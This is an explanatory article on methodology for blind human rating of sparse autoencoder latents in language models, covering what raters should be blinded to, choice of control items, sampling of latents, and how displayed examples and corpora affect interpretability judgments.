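# Blind human rating protocols for sparse autoencoder latents

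## What is rated, and why raters are not told its source

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person might understand. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. Each number is the output of one neuron. Studying neurons one at a time mostly fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than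 it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It consists of an encoder (left) and a decoder (right):

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the layer's list of numbers at one token. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step). The result, f(x), is usually a much longer list than x, and most of its entries are zero. The decoder uses the few non-zero entries to compute x̂, an approximation of x. In the standard method, training penalises the squared difference between x and x̂ and the total size of the entries in f(x), which keeps most of them at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to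 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons, but did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

Each entry of f(x) is a latent (many papers call it a feature), and its value at a token is its activation there. An activating example is a passage of text on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked. Each latent also has a column in the decoder matrix, a fixed direction that it adds to the layer's activity whenever it is active. Researchers can multiply that direction by the model's output weights to estimate which next tokens the latent directly makes more or less likely. These are the latent's logit effects. A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token.

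### An item as a rater meets it

Suppose that a rater opens item 217 of a session. The latent is invented, but the layout follows common practice.

| Activation | Text, with the active token in bold |
|---|---|
| 9.3 | Applications must reach the office **by** Friday 14 March. |
| 8.1 | Return the signed form no later **than** noon. |
| 5.6 | The council has **until** the end of June to reply. |
| 2.2 | It is a first novel **by** a retired schoolteacher. |
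| 0.8 | She left the umbrella **by** the door. |

The logit effects appear beside the table. The latent most raises the chances of "midnight", "noon", "Friday" and "tomorrow", and most lowers those of "accident" and "himself".

The rater has to decide whether one explanation covers everything shown. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who introduced the Gated SAE, a variant of the standard design, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, asked raters to write down an explanation if they found one and then to answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was interpretable. This judgment relies on the idea of a monosemantic latent, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define as one that activates on a single coherent concept and not on several unrelated patterns.

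Item 217 is a borderline case, where raters can disagree without either being clearly wrong. "Deadlines" explains the top three rows and the promoted tokens, but not the novel or the umbrella, which share only the word "by" with the first row. One rater will write "deadlines", treat the weak rows as noise and answer Yes. Another will see a latent that mixes deadlines with a preposition and answer Maybe or No.

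### Why ask people at all

For any SAE, it takes very little compute to measure how closely x̂ matches x and how many latents are active on a typical token. Neither measure would help with item 217. Reconstruction error depends on the sum of the active latents' contributions, so latents that each mixed two unrelated topics could still add up to the right total. Zhang and Wang make the general point that monosemanticity is a property of a single latent, while reconstruction error describes the whole set.

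An SAE can account for most of the variance in its data and still miss most of the true directions behind it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions so that they could check which ones an SAE had found. In their more realistic setting, where some directions occurred far more often than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%.

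Researchers have looked for a better metric. Bricken and colleagues tried a measure of total information, found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. The preprint of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) called the standard measures "only imperfect proxies" and reported no consensus on how to gauge interpretability. The situation had not improved much by 2026. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite, and advised researchers to stop using two of them. At some settings both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

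The most direct alternative to human rating is automated interpretability, in which one language model writes an explanation of a latent and another uses it to predict where the latent will be active. The scores are repeatable, with five runs on the same SAE in Chanin's audit giving a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder held at, or close to, its random starting values, and these scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Somebody has to look at the latents to determine whether the scoring is too lenient or partly random SAEs really do contain latents that people can understand.

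Human ratings are also a proxy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues want to know whether the latents are useful for further work, and they use the ratings as a plausible substitute for measuring that.

### What blinding prevents

The people best able to judge a latent are often the people who built the method. At Anthropic the annotator was one of the paper's authors, and in the Gated SAE study every rater was an author or a colleague. Suppose item 217 is shown to a rater who has spent six months working on a new kind of SAE. If the screen names that SAE as the source, the rater has a reason to keep looking until they think of "deadlines", and then to dismiss the umbrella, whereas they may stop at the umbrella if the screen names the old method. The preference can also affect the score, because a rater who sees the same partial pattern in both cases may round "Maybe" up for the new SAE and down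 for the old method. Raters can do this without being dishonest. Blinding withholds the source so that a rater's generosity cannot favour one method.

In medicine, the first of these errors is called the Rosenthal effect. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes it as the tendency of investigators who are looking for a response to interpret what they see as that response even when it is absent. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded with unblinded assessors within the same trials. Odds ratios, a common measure of a treatment's effect, were 0.86 times as large without blinding (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). A figure below 1 means that the treatment looked better when assessors were unblinded. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty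 of this evidence as moderate.

The size of the bias seems to depend on how much judgement an outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives a ratio of 1.01, practically no effect, for objective and subjective outcomes pooled together. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes the ratio was 0.64, but that figure comes from one underlying study, and its interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96. The second figure is the closer parallel because whether a latent is interpretable is a highly subjective question, but a ratio measured in trials of patients may not hold for ratings of text snippets.

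Another remedy is to use raters with no stake in the result. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers scored latents and neurons from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. But crowdworkers may miss what a specialist would catch. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that was active on some strings of base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and not on others, with no obvious rule. Closer inspection showed that it responded to the strings that encoded ordinary text. Few people outside the field would have worked this out, and studies that require such expertise usually have to accept raters who care about the result, which makes blinding more important.

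### Blind to what

A description of a rating protocol as "blind" should specify what the raters don't know. The minimum is blinding to method, which means raters don't know which SAE an item came from or whether it is a latent or a neuron.

A protocol can also hide the layer and site from raters. The site is the place in a layer whose activity the SAE decomposes. It may be the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; or the residual stream, the running total to which both add. A rater who knows that an item comes from a late layer may expect it to concern the next word, and interpret the logit effects to fit. If the methods are unevenly spread over the layers, knowing the layer also helps a rater guess the method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hid the SAE, layer and site, but because of a debugging issue, raters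 saw the attention latents of one model, Gemma-7B, in a separate batch and so knew their site.

Raters should not see automated scores either. A rater who first reads a language model's explanation, or sees that it scored 0.95, no longer gives an independent opinion, so any later comparison of human and automated scores partly compares the automated score with itself. Other statistics can reveal the source. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used language models as judges, gave each latent an anonymous number that hid its architecture, its place in the decoder and how often it was active. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) withheld activation magnitudes as well as method names. Withholding magnitudes also removes useful evidence. Without the left-hand column of the table above, a judge of item 217 would have no grounds for treating the umbrella as noise.

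Raters can also be blind to one another, and agreement between their descriptions is informative only if none of them has seen another's. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected latents together, which gives one considered opinion but no measure of how often two people would differ. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) collected ratings from four people and two AI models, who saw sets of images for 100 latents without method labels, and measured how closely their descriptions agreed.

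### What "double-blind" can mean here

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran what they call a "small double-blind study". Lang and Stroup write in *Who knew?* (2020) that people in medicine commonly take the term to mean that two groups in a trial do not know which participants are receiving the treatment under test. Pitre and colleagues take these groups to be the patients and the people who treat or study them, but there is little agreement on which groups the term covers. Lang and Stroup cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes another in which trial authors gave 15 meanings, and most believed theirs was the usual one. In 2010, CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, told researchers to abandon the term. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks them to report who was blinded, such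 as participants, care providers, outcome assessors or data analysts.

Latents have no expectations that could affect the result, so a rating study has no counterpart to the blinded patient in a double-blind trial. The people who could be blinded are those who prepare the items, rate them and analyse the answers. The Gated SAE paper describes blinding only for the raters. Since the raters were researchers, "double-blind" may mean that the same people were blind both as investigators and as assessors. The term does not establish that the analysis was blind. The preprint credits one author with implementing the study and another with designing and analysing it, but the term does not show whether either of them also rated latents or saw the method labels while working on the results.

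Lang and Stroup would drop the adjective and have each study report who was blinded, to what, how, and whether the blinding worked, noting anyone who had two roles. The Gated SAE study would then report that its raters were all authors or colleagues. They rated items in random order without being shown the source, so they were blind to the SAE, layer and site, except for Gemma-7B attention, where they knew the site.

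### How many, or which is better

A rating study can measure what share of an SAE's latents people can interpret, or test whether one method's latents are more interpretable than another's. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Bricken and colleagues make both when they call their latents "significantly more interpretable than neurons, and quite interpretable in absolute terms".

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* uses human ratings to assess the interpretability of each SAE in absolute terms. Two raters inspected 30 randomly sampled latents from each SAE and judged whether each latent had a clear explanation. They expected to make mistakes in both directions, accepting some polysemantic latents out of overconfidence and failing to recognize some abstract ones. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses ratings to compare SAE designs. Five raters each judged whether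 latents from JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, presented in random order, were mostly monosemantic. The three designs received similar ratings.

Blinding matters most when raters compare methods. Suppose two methods each produce 100 latents, of which 60 are clear, 20 are hopeless and 20 are borderline, like item 217. A strict rater accepts 60 from each method and a lenient rater accepts 80, so if both are blind, each correctly finds no difference between the methods. But a rater who knows the source, and is lenient with the new method and strict with the old one, accepts 80 from the new method and 60 from the old, though the two are equally good. Real differences between SAE designs are often small, so a much weaker preference could decide which one is rated higher.

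Blinding is less useful for estimating the share of latents that are interpretable. It cannot settle whether that share is 60% or 80%, because the answer depends on how strict the rater is, and a blind rater may still be lenient out of a wish to see SAEs succeed. Even when comparing methods, leniency cancels out only if the methods have similar numbers of borderline latents. Suppose 100 latents are rated from each of two methods, and 60 from each are clearly interpretable, but the first method has 30 borderline latents and the second has 10. A strict blind rater would call a tie, while a lenient blind rater would put the first method 20 percentage points ahead.

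## Choosing the latents and the controls

Raters see only a tiny part of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues scored a total of 162 latents and neurons, while some SAEs now have about a million latents. The result therefore depends heavily on how the organisers choose the latents and what else they show raters for comparison.

### Drawing the pool

The usual rule is to draw latents uniformly at random, since people who pick them by hand tend to choose ones they can already explain. In part of their study, Bricken and colleagues examined latents for Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew, which they said they had "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They used a separate set of ratings to assess how interpretable the typical latent was.

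Some latents can't be sampled for rating because they have few or no examples to show. Dead latents are never, or almost never, active. In the 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 latents were active on none of 100 million examples. Another 292, which they called "ultralow density", were active on fewer than one in a million and had other unusual properties. That leaves fewer than 100 activating examples for each, which is not much to choose from if the display is meant to cover the latent's whole range. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from further analysis.

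That left 3,636 live latents, or 89% of the total. If raters accept 70% of a random sample of these, the estimate is about 2,545 interpretable latents, which is 70% of the live latents but 62% of all the SAE's latents. Either percentage is legitimate if the study states its denominator.

The difference can be much larger, and it can favour one method. *Jumping Ahead* reports that around 40% of latents were dead at one layer in Gated SAEs trained with the original recipe, while JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents. If raters accepted 70% of the live latents from a Gated and a TopK SAE at that layer, the two would tie. But the Gated SAE would have only 42 interpretable latents for every 100 it started with, and the TopK SAE nearly 70.

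Papers have no standard cutoff for calling a latent "dead". *Jumping Ahead* uses one token in ten million, and Korznikov and colleagues use one in a million. A fixed cutoff also removes more latents from a wider SAE. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents on the same activations, and found that most latents fired less often as the width grew. The organisers should set the cutoff before rating begins, apply it to every method, and report how many latents it removed from each.

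A uniform draw is also likely to miss the most frequently active latents. *Jumping Ahead* found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and that these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,072 latents, or at most 78, so a random sample of 135 will probably contain none. Yet if there were 78, nearly eight of them would be active on an average token. A uniform sample therefore estimates how interpretable the typical latent is. To estimate how interpretable the typical activation is, a study can draw a random token and then one of the latents active on it.

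### Matching the methods

If method A's latents come from an early layer and method B's from a late one, a difference in ratings may be due to the layers rather than the methods. The same is true if the latents come from different sites. In *Jumping Ahead*, where a language model did the scoring, latents from the middle of the three layers and from the attention output scored worst.

Width matters because a latent in a narrow SAE often seems to split into several latents in a wider SAE, and these more specialised latents may be easier or harder to name. The last thing to match is sparsity, the average number of latents active per token. The frequently active latents in JumpReLU SAEs, for example, became more interpretable as the SAEs became sparser.

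The human study in *Jumping Ahead* matched all four. It used three SAE designs, which differ in how they decide which latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. A Gated SAE decides whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. The SAEs all had 131,072 latents, and the team trained them on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 42 layers.

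The team used three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) at each of three layers (9, 20 and 31). For each of three SAE designs at each of these nine places, they picked the SAEs whose average number of active latents was closest to 20, 75 and 150, which gave 81 SAEs. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order. This produced 405 ratings, or 135 per design but only five per SAE.

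Every rater rated 27 latents from each design, spread evenly over the layers, sites and sparsity levels. A strict rater, or a layer full of obscure latents, therefore affected all three designs alike. Because the three designs received similar ratings, the team concluded that JumpReLU's more accurate reconstruction did not make its latents less interpretable.

The study matched the SAEs on sparsity, and at equal sparsity the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's activations more faithfully than the Gated ones. Matching on reconstruction error instead would have paired each JumpReLU SAE with a less sparse Gated SAE, and the ratings might then have favoured JumpReLU. That comparison would be more useful to a researcher who needs a certain reconstruction accuracy and wants the most interpretable SAE that reaches it.

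*Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, presents the same result, but Lieberum and colleagues reprinted the chart of the 405 ratings rather than running a second study. The ratings come from only three layers of one model, while the collection includes SAEs for every layer of that model and of a smaller one, as well as some for a larger one.

A three-way tie is also hard to interpret, because raters who could not tell a good latent from a bad one would give three similar sets of answers. The human study included no neurons or random units to test whether its raters could tell the difference. The automated study included such a check, a JumpReLU SAE with random weights, whose latents scored markedly worse than those of the trained SAEs but clearly above zero.

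### What each control rules out

A control is an item from a comparison condition, mixed in with the latents and shown in the same format. Different controls address different reasons to doubt a good score.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Display neurons from the same layer | The layer was already this easy to read without an SAE |
| Rival architecture | Train another SAE design, matched as above | Any SAE would have scored as well |
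| Random directions | Measure activity along a random direction and keep only the high values | Any direction looks meaningful |
| SAE with random weights | Leave some or all of the SAE's weights at their starting values | Training the SAE added nothing |
| SAE trained on a random model | Randomise the language model's weights, then train an SAE on it | The patterns come from the text, whatever the model has learned |
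| Shuffled displays | Swap examples between latents | Raters see patterns in unrelated texts |
| Known-good latents | Add latents whose meaning other tests have confirmed | Raters were inattentive or misunderstood the task |

### Neurons

Neurons are the most common control, and latents usually get much higher ratings. In the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, the annotator could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron.

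*Sparse Feature Circuits* has the most informative neuron controls because it chose neurons and latents in the same three ways. It took a random sample of each, the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a verb agreement task, and the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task called Bias in Bios. In the agreement task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject across a relative clause. The Bias in Bios task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The SAEs came from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Raters saw the tokens on which a neuron or latent was most active, the next-token probabilities that changed most when the researchers switched it off, and example texts. They wrote a description and scored interpretability from 0 to 100.

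| How the units were chosen | Neurons, mean score | Latents, mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 | 20.2 |
| Largest effect, agreement task | 30.2 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| Largest effect, Bias in Bios | 36.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |

Choosing units by their effect on a task raised latents' scores a great deal but hardly changed neurons' scores. Without the second and third neuron groups, a reader might suspect that any unit that matters for a task is easier to interpret. The same family of SAEs averages 53 or 82 depending on which latents the researchers sample, so we can infer little about an SAE as a whole from the scores of latents in a circuit.

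The paper calls its raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. It does not report how many took part, or whether they knew which units were neurons. They might have guessed from the activations, because a latent is never negative and is zero on most tokens. "Neuron" in this paper means any single coordinate of the model's activity, including coordinates of the residual stream, and these can be negative and active almost everywhere. One neuron in the appendix is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others. A researcher who had seen SAE latents would probably notice the difference, so some of the 20-point gap between random latents and random neurons could reflect what raters expected. Knowing the type of unit can't explain the rise from 52.8 to 81.5, because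 both groups were latents.

The broad definition of a neuron also weakens the control. Inside an MLP, the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect a single neuron to have its own meaning. That reason doesn't apply to a coordinate of the residual stream, so a demanding neuron control should use neurons from inside the MLP.

The paper reports that raters often labelled units by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the scores for the agreement task, where the important latents are largely grammatical, so the gap between 62.3 and 81.5 may not reflect a real difference between the two circuits.

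### Random SAEs and random models

Korznikov and colleagues argued for a tougher control using partly random SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 200 live latents from each version and used GPT-4o-mini to score them. It described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5.

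The partly random SAEs came in three versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's output direction stayed random and the encoder learned freely.
- In the soft-frozen version, the output direction could move, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when each latent is active stayed random, and the SAE learned only the activation threshold and the decoder.

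With the BatchTopK SAE design, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The researchers also read the top-scoring latents themselves and found abstract concepts even in the partly random SAEs. One description was "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines", which would fit item 217.

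How worrying this is for a human study depends on which half of the SAE is random. The encoder determines which examples a rater sees, and the decoder determines the logit effects. In the soft-frozen version the encoder was free to learn, so its latents could respond to sensible groups of texts whatever their output directions were. The decoder also wasn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to another direction orthogonal to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model typically have one of about 0.02. The near tie shows that a high automated score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right directions, but not that random examples look as coherent as learned ones. The version with a frozen encoder tests that more directly, and it did clearly worse.

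Even so, random latents of this kind are probably harder to beat than neurons. Similar texts tend to produce similar activations in the model, so many of the texts that score very high along even a randomly chosen direction may be alike. A random SAE benefits from this because its latents are active on few tokens. A neuron is active on many more, so a display that covers its whole range will contain plenty of unrelated text. Latents differ from neurons both in their directions and in how rarely they are active, so either difference could explain a win over neurons. Comparing them with equally sparse random latents isolates the effect of the learned directions. None of these studies showed neurons and random latents to the same human raters, so the ranking of the two controls remains an inference.

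A fully random SAE is easier to outperform than a partly frozen one, but not always easy. Korznikov and colleagues also examined images that activated trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images and text. At two of the four layers, some trained latents showed clearer concepts, but at the other two, many were ambiguous.

Another control is an SAE trained normally on a language model whose learned structure has been destroyed. Bricken and colleagues made such a model by shuffling the entries within each of a trained model's weight matrices. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They took this as evidence that the trained model's activity has a richer structure than the text alone would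 give it.

This comparison relied on the researchers' own inspection. In a blind rating study, a rater who follows the instructions should answer Yes for a latent that responds only to "nature", because it is perfectly monosemantic. An SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing could therefore get a respectable score. To address this, organisers can count single-token latents separately or ask for a second rating of how complex the concept is, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* did.

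### Checking the raters

Shuffled displays and known-good latents are controls that test the raters. To make a shuffled version of item 217, an organiser would keep the column of activations and replace each text with one from a different latent of the same SAE, taken from a similar point in that latent's activation range. The logit effects would come from yet another latent. Raters should answer No because nothing connects the rows.

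The share of shuffled items that raters accept is a false-positive rate, and it can correct the main result. Let y be the share of real latents that raters accept, f the share of shuffled displays that they accept, and p the true share of interpretable latents. If raters accept every interpretable latent, and accept uninterpretable ones as often as shuffled displays, then

$$y = p + f(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{y - f}{1 - f}.$$

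With y at 72% and f at 12%, p is about 68%. The second assumption biases this estimate upward. A polysemantic latent that mixes two topics still looks more orderly than five unrelated texts, so raters will mistake it for an interpretable latent more often than they do a shuffled display. If raters miss no interpretable latents, the true share is probably below 68%.

Known-good latents help detect the opposite error, answering No to a good latent. The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is a good candidate because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. A rater who answers No to it has probably stopped reading. However, when the latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, so a careful rater could reasonably answer Maybe if the display includes weak examples. Raters from the field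 may also recognise a famous latent and answer from memory, so less well-known latents are safer. Ratings of the known-good latents should be left out of the final percentages.

### Seven out of twenty

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, report the percentage of latents that were interpretable but give no control to compare it with. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, on a model that takes a cell's gene names, ranked by how active each gene is, and predicts the cell's type. From one layer they drew 20 random latents, each active on at least 1 in 10,000 tokens, a cutoff 100 times higher than the one Bricken and colleagues used. They called a latent "gene-level interpretable" if it consistently responded to tokens from a particular gene or gene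 family, and 7 of the 20 (35%) met this definition.

With 20 latents, the 95% confidence interval around the 35% figure runs from about 15% to 59%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still be hard to tell whether 35% is good or bad because the paper has no ratings of neurons from the same layer. The transcoder may have improved on them greatly or not at all. The paper also does not report how many people judged the latents or whether they worked blind.

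Unusually, Hosokawa and colleagues list all 20 latents with their verdicts, so readers can see how much the results depended on the judge. The judge passed a latent for the token "X" in the genes YBX1 and YBX3 but failed one for "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2, though each description names two closely related genes. A more lenient judge could have passed several more latents.

The most helpful control would probably be a transcoder trained on a shuffled version of the cell model. The model's tokeniser cuts gene names into pieces, and the descriptions in the list tie each of the 20 latents to a single piece. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents when they shuffled their model's weights. If the control also produced about 7 in 20, the 35% would mostly reflect how the tokeniser divides gene names. If it produced none, the 35% would be evidence that the model had learned something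 about genes.

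## Choosing the examples and context shown to raters

A latent that is active on one token in a thousand has about 100,000 activating examples in a sample of 100 million tokens. A rater reads perhaps 10 to 40 of them, each cut to a sentence or less. The organisers choose which examples to show and how much surrounding text to include, and their selection can determine whether the latent passes.

### How much text to show

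Bricken and colleagues showed the active token with four tokens on each side. This context is quick to read and suits latents that respond to a word or a short phrase, but not latents that depend on something much earlier in the text.

Attention outputs contain many latents of that kind, because attention moves information between tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports hundreds of "induction" latents, which predict that a word will be followed by whatever followed it last time. One of them predicts "board". It is active on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and would be active on a second "key" after "keyboard". If the earlier word is sixty tokens back, a nine-token window shows the rater "black" in one row and "key" in the next, without the earlier words that connect them. The rater would answer No even though the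 latent has a precise description. Other latents in the study responded to the general subject of a passage, such as pets, which a short window may not reveal.

To deal with this, the researchers calculated how much each earlier token added to the latent's activation and included the results in the display, so it could point to "blackboard" wherever it was. They could do this because an attention output is a linear function of the earlier tokens' contributions if the attention pattern is held fixed. This helps more than a longer window, which the rater would have to search. But it works only for attention outputs, so it would give their latents an advantage in a study that compares sites.

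Automated studies tend to use longer windows. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed a language model 32 tokens per example and expected to miss latents that respond to longer contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used up to 40 tokens in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Scores barely changed when Paulo, Mallen and colleagues varied the length. This suggests that length matters little for the typical latent, but they reported medians over about 500 latents, which would hardly change if 20 of those latents needed a full page of context.

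Most language models process text from left to right, so text after the active token cannot have caused the activation. In the first row of item 217, the latent is active on "by" before the model has processed "Friday". The later text still helps raters because it shows what the latent may be predicting. Bricken and colleagues describe a DNA latent that is active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins. A rater who saw only the preceding text would find a stray hyphen. However, raters who see the later text may explain the activation by a word the model had not yet processed. Printing that text in grey can reduce this risk.

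Feeding the model short passages can make some latents look dead, which removes them from the pool before any excerpts are cut for raters. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through an SAE with 131,000 latents. On average, 15% of the latents in each layer never activated when the passages were 256 tokens long, compared with 5% at 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

### Marks and numbers of examples

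Displays usually highlight the active tokens, and some also print the activations. Printing the activations raised median scores by only 0.01 in the study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues. People may rely on the printed activations more, as with the umbrella in item 217.

Highlighting draws attention to the token and away from its surroundings. One latent in the same study was active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because", and the explaining model described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. A second model used that description in two tests. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the correct tokens were marked in each text, and scored 0.90. In the detection test, it judged whether the latent was active anywhere in each unmarked text, and scored 0.43, worse than guessing. A human rater who sees "is" highlighted in every row could easily write "linking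 verbs" and answer Yes, although the description is almost no help in predicting which sentences activate the latent.

Adding texts that contain the same token but don't activate the latent would expose the problem. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for the language model that wrote their automated explanations. Of the 49 examples they gave it, 34 came from across the activation range, five were random, and ten showed the latent's strongest tokens in different contexts. Organisers have to search for these contrasting texts, because a random text will rarely contain the right token.

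Raters who see more examples are more likely to encounter a latent's second meaning. If an unrelated meaning accounts for 10% of a latent's activations, five random examples will miss it 59% of the time, 20 will miss it 12% of the time, and 40 will miss it 1.5% of the time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that extra examples raised scores slightly and then stopped helping, but they showed the examples to a language model, which doesn't get tired as human raters do. Forty examples of 32 tokens come to nearly 1,000 words, so a person rating 100 latents would have to read nearly 100,000 words. Most human studies therefore have to choose between more latents and more examples of each.

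### Logit effects

Some latents are easier to understand from what they make the model write than from the text that activates them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that led the model to produce words about reputation, though the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance. A rater would probably reject it on the examples alone and accept it after seeing the tokens it promotes. Leaving out logit effects therefore favours latents that detect something in the input.

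Showing raters a latent's direct logit effects can favour late layers. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, where a latent's effect on the next token is direct and approximately linear. In a deep model, much of an early latent's effect passes through later layers, so the list of its direct logit effects may be meaningless and lead raters to mark down a good latent.

Logit effects have one advantage over examples, because an SAE cannot get sensible logit effects from patterns in the text alone. Bricken and colleagues scored latents from both the real model and their shuffled model. The shuffled model's latents had the higher median score when a language model predicted activations, because so many of them responded to a single token. They scored lower than the real model's latents in the human ratings, partly because the annotator gave credit for logit effects that fitted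 the explanation, and the shuffled model's never did.

### The corpus

Activating examples also depend on which text the organisers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A rater would have found a clear pattern in any one of these sets, but each set suggested a different explanation.

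The researchers tested how common this was using sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were strong activators or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
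| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT's activity is laid out. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours. That would also explain why random directions did as well as neurons, which is a strong reason to include random directions as a control in any study that shows only top examples. In the last row, at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets, so raters shown only a few examples may see patterns that arise by chance.

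More recent work finds a problem in SAE latents related to the one in BERT's neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used language models to score about 250 latents per experiment, taking examples from the Pile (a large mixed corpus used to train many SAEs), general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. For the smaller of their two models, the average detection score hardly depended on the corpus, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual latents did. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score across corpora and about 0 if the scores are unrelated. It was 0.15 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger one.

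Some of that variation is legitimate, since a latent for program code should look different on Wikipedia. But correlations between random draws of examples from the same corpus were also low, at 0.18 and 0.07. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Small samples may explain part of this. Each corpus sample had 320,000 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would have had only about 32 activations.

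If human ratings behave in the same way, a percentage calculated over many latents is fairly reliable, but a rating of a single latent is much less so. Organisers can check this by preparing two independent displays for some of the latents. Giving every rater the same display hides the problem, because the raters may all agree about an unrepresentative set of examples.

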